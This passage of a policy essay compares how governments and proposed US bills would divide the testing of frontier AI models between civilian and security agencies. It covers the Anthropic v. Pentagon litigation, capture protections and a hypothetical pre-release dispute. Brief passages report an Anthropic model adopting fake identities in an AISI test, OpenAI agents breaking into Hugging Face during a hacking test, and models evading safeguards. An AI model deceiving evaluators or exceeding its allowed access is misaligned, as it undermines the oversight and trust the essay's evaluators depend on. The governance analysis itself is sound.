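The Pentagon won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law that Lin applied concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no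 bad motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military could not use old versions forever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The dissent seems to capture Congress's intent better, though the majority can fairly reply that "any person" is broad.

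The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removed the other designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the wider ban on business with military contractors. According to the Clearinghouse, the appeal in that case was still pending in October. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The judges had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. Since 2018 the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases.

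Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A developer that has seen this may share a model with the NSA out of fear, or withhold it because the NSA is also part of the Defense Department. Civilian control would not remove the problem, since the Commerce Department used export rules to force two Anthropic models off the market in June.

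### Protections

Several common protections against capture lose some of their force when the agency's work is secret.

| Protection | What it makes harder | When the subject is classified |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the head | Firing someone over an unwelcome finding | Works as well as before |
| Independent funding | Threatening the agency's budget | Works, but outsiders can't check the spending |
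| Published criteria | Treating one company better than another | Mostly fails |
| Inspector general | Hiding misconduct inside the agency | Works if investigators have clearances and nobody blocks them |
| Congressional committees | Hiding pressure from legislators | Works through a few members and cleared staff |
| Courts | Punishing a company unlawfully | Weaker, because the company may not see the evidence |

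A fixed term protects an official only if the law also limits the president's reasons for firing them. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Even a legal limit may not help much. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while they challenged their removal, although the law restricted his reasons for firing them.

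Congress could fund an evaluator outside the annual budget, as it did the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024, but Congress cut the maximum the bureau can receive the next year. Fees from AI companies could also fund CAISI. This would make it less dependent on politicians but more dependent on the companies, unless the law made the fees compulsory and set the amount.

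Published criteria let a company show that an agency has treated it differently from a rival. The NSA can't publish its whole test without spoiling it, but it could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for an exception. An inspector general with clearances could then check whether the staff had followed them. But the Secretary of Defense can stop his department's inspector general from doing an audit that involves intelligence matters if he considers it necessary for national security, though he has to tell Congress. Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

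Congressional committees can see secret material, but they depend on what the agency sends them. One of the laws that Hegseth used required him to explain to several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices with no such explanation, and Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more. Members did ask in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. They could ask because the halt was public, whereas only members briefed on the NSA's programme would notice if one of its findings were missing.

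Courts can act quickly. Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary order 17 days after it sued, although her final ruling took more than five months. But judges often defer to the government on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", weighing the military's needs against financial harm to "a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic won in California largely because it could compare the Pentagon's memorandum with its emails and changing explanations. If a company challenged a classified finding, the judge might have to review the evidence alone, without the company's response.

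Employees are sometimes the last protection against capture. A CAISI employee who saw a superior change an unclassified finding for political reasons could generally tell a reporter about the pressure, but could not reveal the company's trade secrets. An NSA employee who saw this happen to a classified finding could lawfully share the details only with people authorized to receive them, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees, so the public might hear nothing unless one of them acted.

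## How can the work be divided between civilian and security agencies?

A government can have a civilian agency run the tests and share the results with a security agency, roughly as Britain does. France has put a national security office and an economic office jointly in charge. The European Union relies on a civilian regulator that can demand access to a model. In the United States, three bills would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model, and another would have the Energy Department do the testing. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse.

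### Britain

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it has had close ties to security officials from the start. In 2023, when it was still a temporary taskforce, its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Like the NSA, GCHQ both intercepts communications and helps defend its country's networks. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, works with AISI.

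AISI holds all four powers of custody, but only over models that developers agree to share. It does not certify models as safe or decide whether a company may release them.

In May 2024, AISI published results for five models without naming them. It has since named models in its reports and released Inspect, its testing software, so that anyone can run similar tests. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions an AISI report in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". AISI is therefore willing to publish unwelcome findings about a company whose cooperation it needs.

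The April tests of Mythos are the best evidence on whether AISI's placement matters. AISI published its results, while the NSA, which also had the model, published nothing comparable. But CAISI had Mythos too and apparently published no assessment of it, so civilian control alone does not explain AISI's openness. AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISI and ministers who let it publish.

Those ministers can change AISI's priorities without moving it out of its civilian ministry. In February 2025 they shifted it toward security work by replacing "Safety" in its name with "Security", adding a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and saying it would not focus on bias or free speech.

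### France and the European Union

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, began in January 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for business. Its members include the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory, LNE, which does some of the same work as NIST.

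In France, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI is part of the defence secretariat but only protects networks, while a separate service, the DGSE, spies abroad. ANSSI testers who discover a new way into a product therefore don't work for the agency that would most like to use it, though the prime minister's office could still ask them to keep it secret.

INESIA cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or issue findings that bind a developer. Its members devise the tests, and the two steering offices presumably make the final decision on sensitive publications. Much of its early public work came from exercises with other countries' institutes, such as a 2025 test of models' safeguards in ten languages. A purely civilian institute could have done the same work, so we can learn little from it about how the defence secretariat would handle an alarming result, especially one about a French company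 such as Mistral.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the developer's documents don't answer a question, the Office can demand access to the model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then restrict the model or order its withdrawal, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

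The legal powers matter here. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, but it still has to obey the Act, whereas Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI by declining to share it. However, the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use its powers. The Office has mainly published rules and guidance, and the Act's confidentiality provisions limit what it can disclose about a company's model.

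The EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so the EU's AI Office has no equivalent of the NSA to consult. In 2025 the Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help on risks that included hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Contractors can supply many of the skills the Office lacks, but they can't give it the classified information held by the 27 national governments.

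CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and reducing the risks of their models. Governments differ much more over who should check whether the plans work.

### Bills that would put Commerce in charge

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI are now before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who would do the testing.

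Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a hacking test. Kelley reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September with new language on containing models (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

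The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would leave testing to private "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and it would report to the developer and the regulator at the same time, at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers after approving their test methods and checking their independence from the industry.

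Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argued for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But a developer that chooses and pays its verifier can look for a lenient one. The bill would require conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar framework, suggests that the government might test faster and more independently than private verifiers, since there are only about five frontier developers.

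The regulator might not be very independent either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The article suggests this may be an oversight, because an earlier draft gave most of the job to CAISI's director. The July bill does not mention CAISI, so the new regulator could have the legal powers while the testing experience stays at the older centre.

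The SAFE AI Act would have government employees work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

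Maloy is a Republican from Utah, which makes this bill the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Maloy said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would also give CAISI time to hire the evaluators, but CAISI could not hire them on its present budget.

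Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, although Executive Order 14409 rules out using its testing programme as a mandatory licence.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have. California law already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), that law lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so a federal tester would not be the only official checking a company's work.

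Other efforts are less complete. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have established a testing centre within NIST by law, making it harder to abolish. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, who tried to loosen encryption export rules in the 1990s and is now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

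*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help the bills, but sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models above a set level of computing power would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. By June 2026 the bill had not left the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

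This design suits tests for nuclear weapons risks better than tests for hacking, for which the department would need the NSA's help. The department could run some tests in secret, according to the software company ObjectSecurity, so formal civilian control would not guarantee openness.

The sponsors treat the programme partly as research. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says its purpose is to provide Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI, an institute that fears AI could cause human extinction, notes approvingly in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that even nationalization would be an option. A temporary programme lets Congress learn before it chooses a permanent system,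 but the department would have an interest in recommending that it keep the job.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would use the Pentagon's contracts to get information from AI companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' inner settings and whether the models had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The bill would not create a government test, but the Pentagon could learn of a problem before the civilian regulator unless another law required the company to tell both.

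The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change. It would leave the classified test and the final decision with the agencies named in Executive Order 14409, but add outside assessors to make up for the NSA director's two roles. The Defense Department would choose the assessors from federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services and federal officials then decide whether to authorize them.

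These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the security agencies. The NSA sponsors one that the Federation names, a communications and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre could catch an honest technical mistake, but it would risk losing its main customer if it accused the NSA's director of hiding a result. An assessor with a civilian sponsor, or one that also reported to Congress, would risk less by making such an accusation.

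The Federation also wants NIST to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get covered models early. There is currently no public rule for why one power company or bank might qualify and another might not. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified test, so this part of the proposal would be easy to adopt.

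### The designs compared

The table shows who would hold each of the four powers. It uses the July text of FRONTIER. The cell for publication under MONITOR is blank because Hashim and colleagues do not cover it.

| Design | Access to the model | Tests and thresholds | Official finding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | With the developer's consent | AISI | AISI, which can't stop a release | AISI |
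| France's INESIA | With the developer's consent | Its member bodies | None that binds a developer | Presumably its steering offices |
| EU AI Office | By law | The developer, then the Office if needed | European Commission | Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| FRONTIER | By law, for private verifiers | Verifiers, with methods that Commerce approves | Verifiers report; the Commerce Secretary can issue an order | Mainly the developer, with redactions |
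| SAFE AI | By law, for government evaluators | Commerce | Commerce Secretary | Developers, under transparency rules |
| MONITOR | By law, for private verifiers | Verifiers, in a system that Commerce sets up | Commerce, before release | |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | By law | Energy Department | Energy Department | Recommendations to Congress; some tests may be secret |
| Order 14409 with the Federation's changes | With the developer's consent | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with outside assessors | The NSA's director | The government; NIST publishes the criteria for partners |

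### A dispute two weeks before release

Suppose that two weeks before a new model's release, a tester finds that it can break into a firewall that thousands of hospitals and companies use. The developer objects that the tester removed the safeguards that customers would face.

The June export directive against Anthropic's models followed a similar dispute over how serious a vulnerability was. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, takes no side on whether the directive was wise, but argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on legally questionable powers, and gave the company no due process.

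**In Britain,** AISI would tell the developer and could bring in the National Cyber Security Centre, which could warn the firewall's maker. The developer would decide whether to release the model, though ministers could ask it to wait. AISI could publish its scores and tell users to protect their networks, but it would probably not describe the technique until the maker had fixed the flaw. A developer that resented the publicity could refuse to share its next model.

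Under the July version of FRONTIER, the verifier would first have to decide whether the result was an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer would probably argue that one firewall did not meet that standard. If the verifier agreed, the release could go ahead and the matter might wait for the next six-monthly report.

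If the verifier disagreed, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, which would leave about 11 days. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order could last another 90 days, so the two together could hold the model for up to 135 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

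Congress would receive the order, but the public might learn of it only from a leak or a lawsuit. The developer must publish a report on the model's risks when it deploys the model, so it would not yet have to publish one for a blocked model. If the release went ahead, the report would have to include the results of the developer's risk assessments. The developer could redact details for security reasons, but would have to explain the redactions publicly and send the regulator the full version.

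Under Executive Order 14409 with the Federation's changes, the NSA's director would decide whether the model was covered. The outside assessors might find the benchmark faulty, but they could not overrule the director. The developer could release even a covered model on schedule, because the order gives the government no power to stop it. The government would decide how much to tell the developer. The public would probably hear nothing, though a hospital group could use the published criteria to check whether it qualified for early access.

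Someone also has to tell the firewall's maker about any flaw. If the NSA found a previously unknown one, the flaw would have to go through the government's disclosure process, whose deadlines add up to 13 business days, not counting time for a vote. Two weeks contain only ten business days, so the maker could learn of the flaw after the model was already available to attackers.

SAFE AI would handle the developer's objection best, because the government's evaluators would already be inside the company. They could repeat the test with the safeguards on and ask the engineers what had changed. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's views.

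### Objections to dividing custody

The most obvious objection to dividing custody among several agencies is delay. Three agencies that each needed ten days would use the whole 30-day window if they tested one after another, but would have 20 days left to compare results if they tested at the same time. The Federation acknowledges that outside assessors would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the research centres already work for the Defense Department under contract.

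More staff would help only if the agencies could also resolve their disagreements. Under the 1989 memorandum, for example, the NSA could win a dispute with NIST by waiting. FRONTIER's orders expire unless the Secretary justifies them again. This suits a developer with a harmless model, but it is risky if the testers are understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release.

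Having both agencies test a model wastes money if they ask the same questions, and the developer has to help two teams. But a second agency can catch what the first one missed or hid. In the earlier invented example, a security agency reports only 60% of dangerous models because it hides a third of what it finds, while an honest civilian agency reports 75%. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous model escapes both reports only 40% × 25% = 10% of the time. Together they would report 90%, as many as the security agency would report alone if it hid nothing.

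Real testers would do worse than this, because both agencies would probably misjudge the models that are hardest to assess. Using two agencies helps most when their methods differ, and the benefit disappears if the civilian agency has to clear its findings with the NSA before anyone else sees them.

Divided custody can also blur responsibility. If a model that several agencies had examined caused a disaster, each could claim that another had the decisive information. The best answer is to divide the testing but make one named official responsible for the decision, and require written reasons. FRONTIER does this by letting federal officials restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Commerce Secretary. But relying on one official makes a single mistake or act of favouritism more serious, and the bill gives the security agencies no appeal like the one the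 armed forces had under the Atomic Energy Act.

Under the July text, a private verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This discourages leniency, but it may also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for the regulator to pick out the serious warnings.

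Having more testers also means more people could leak a secret or have a model stolen. FRONTIER would let state attorneys general receive incident reports on request, so dozens more offices could hold them. But keeping a secret inside one agency does not remove the risk, as the theft of the EternalBlue exploit from the NSA showed.

Agencies can limit the risk by sharing test results instead of copies of the model, which few officials need. Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, as SAFE AI proposes, so that the model never leaves the company. This works less well for tests involving nuclear questions or classified hacking methods, which the government would not want to bring into a company's building. For those tests, a secure government laboratory would need its own copy of the model and would have to protect it at least as well as the developer does.
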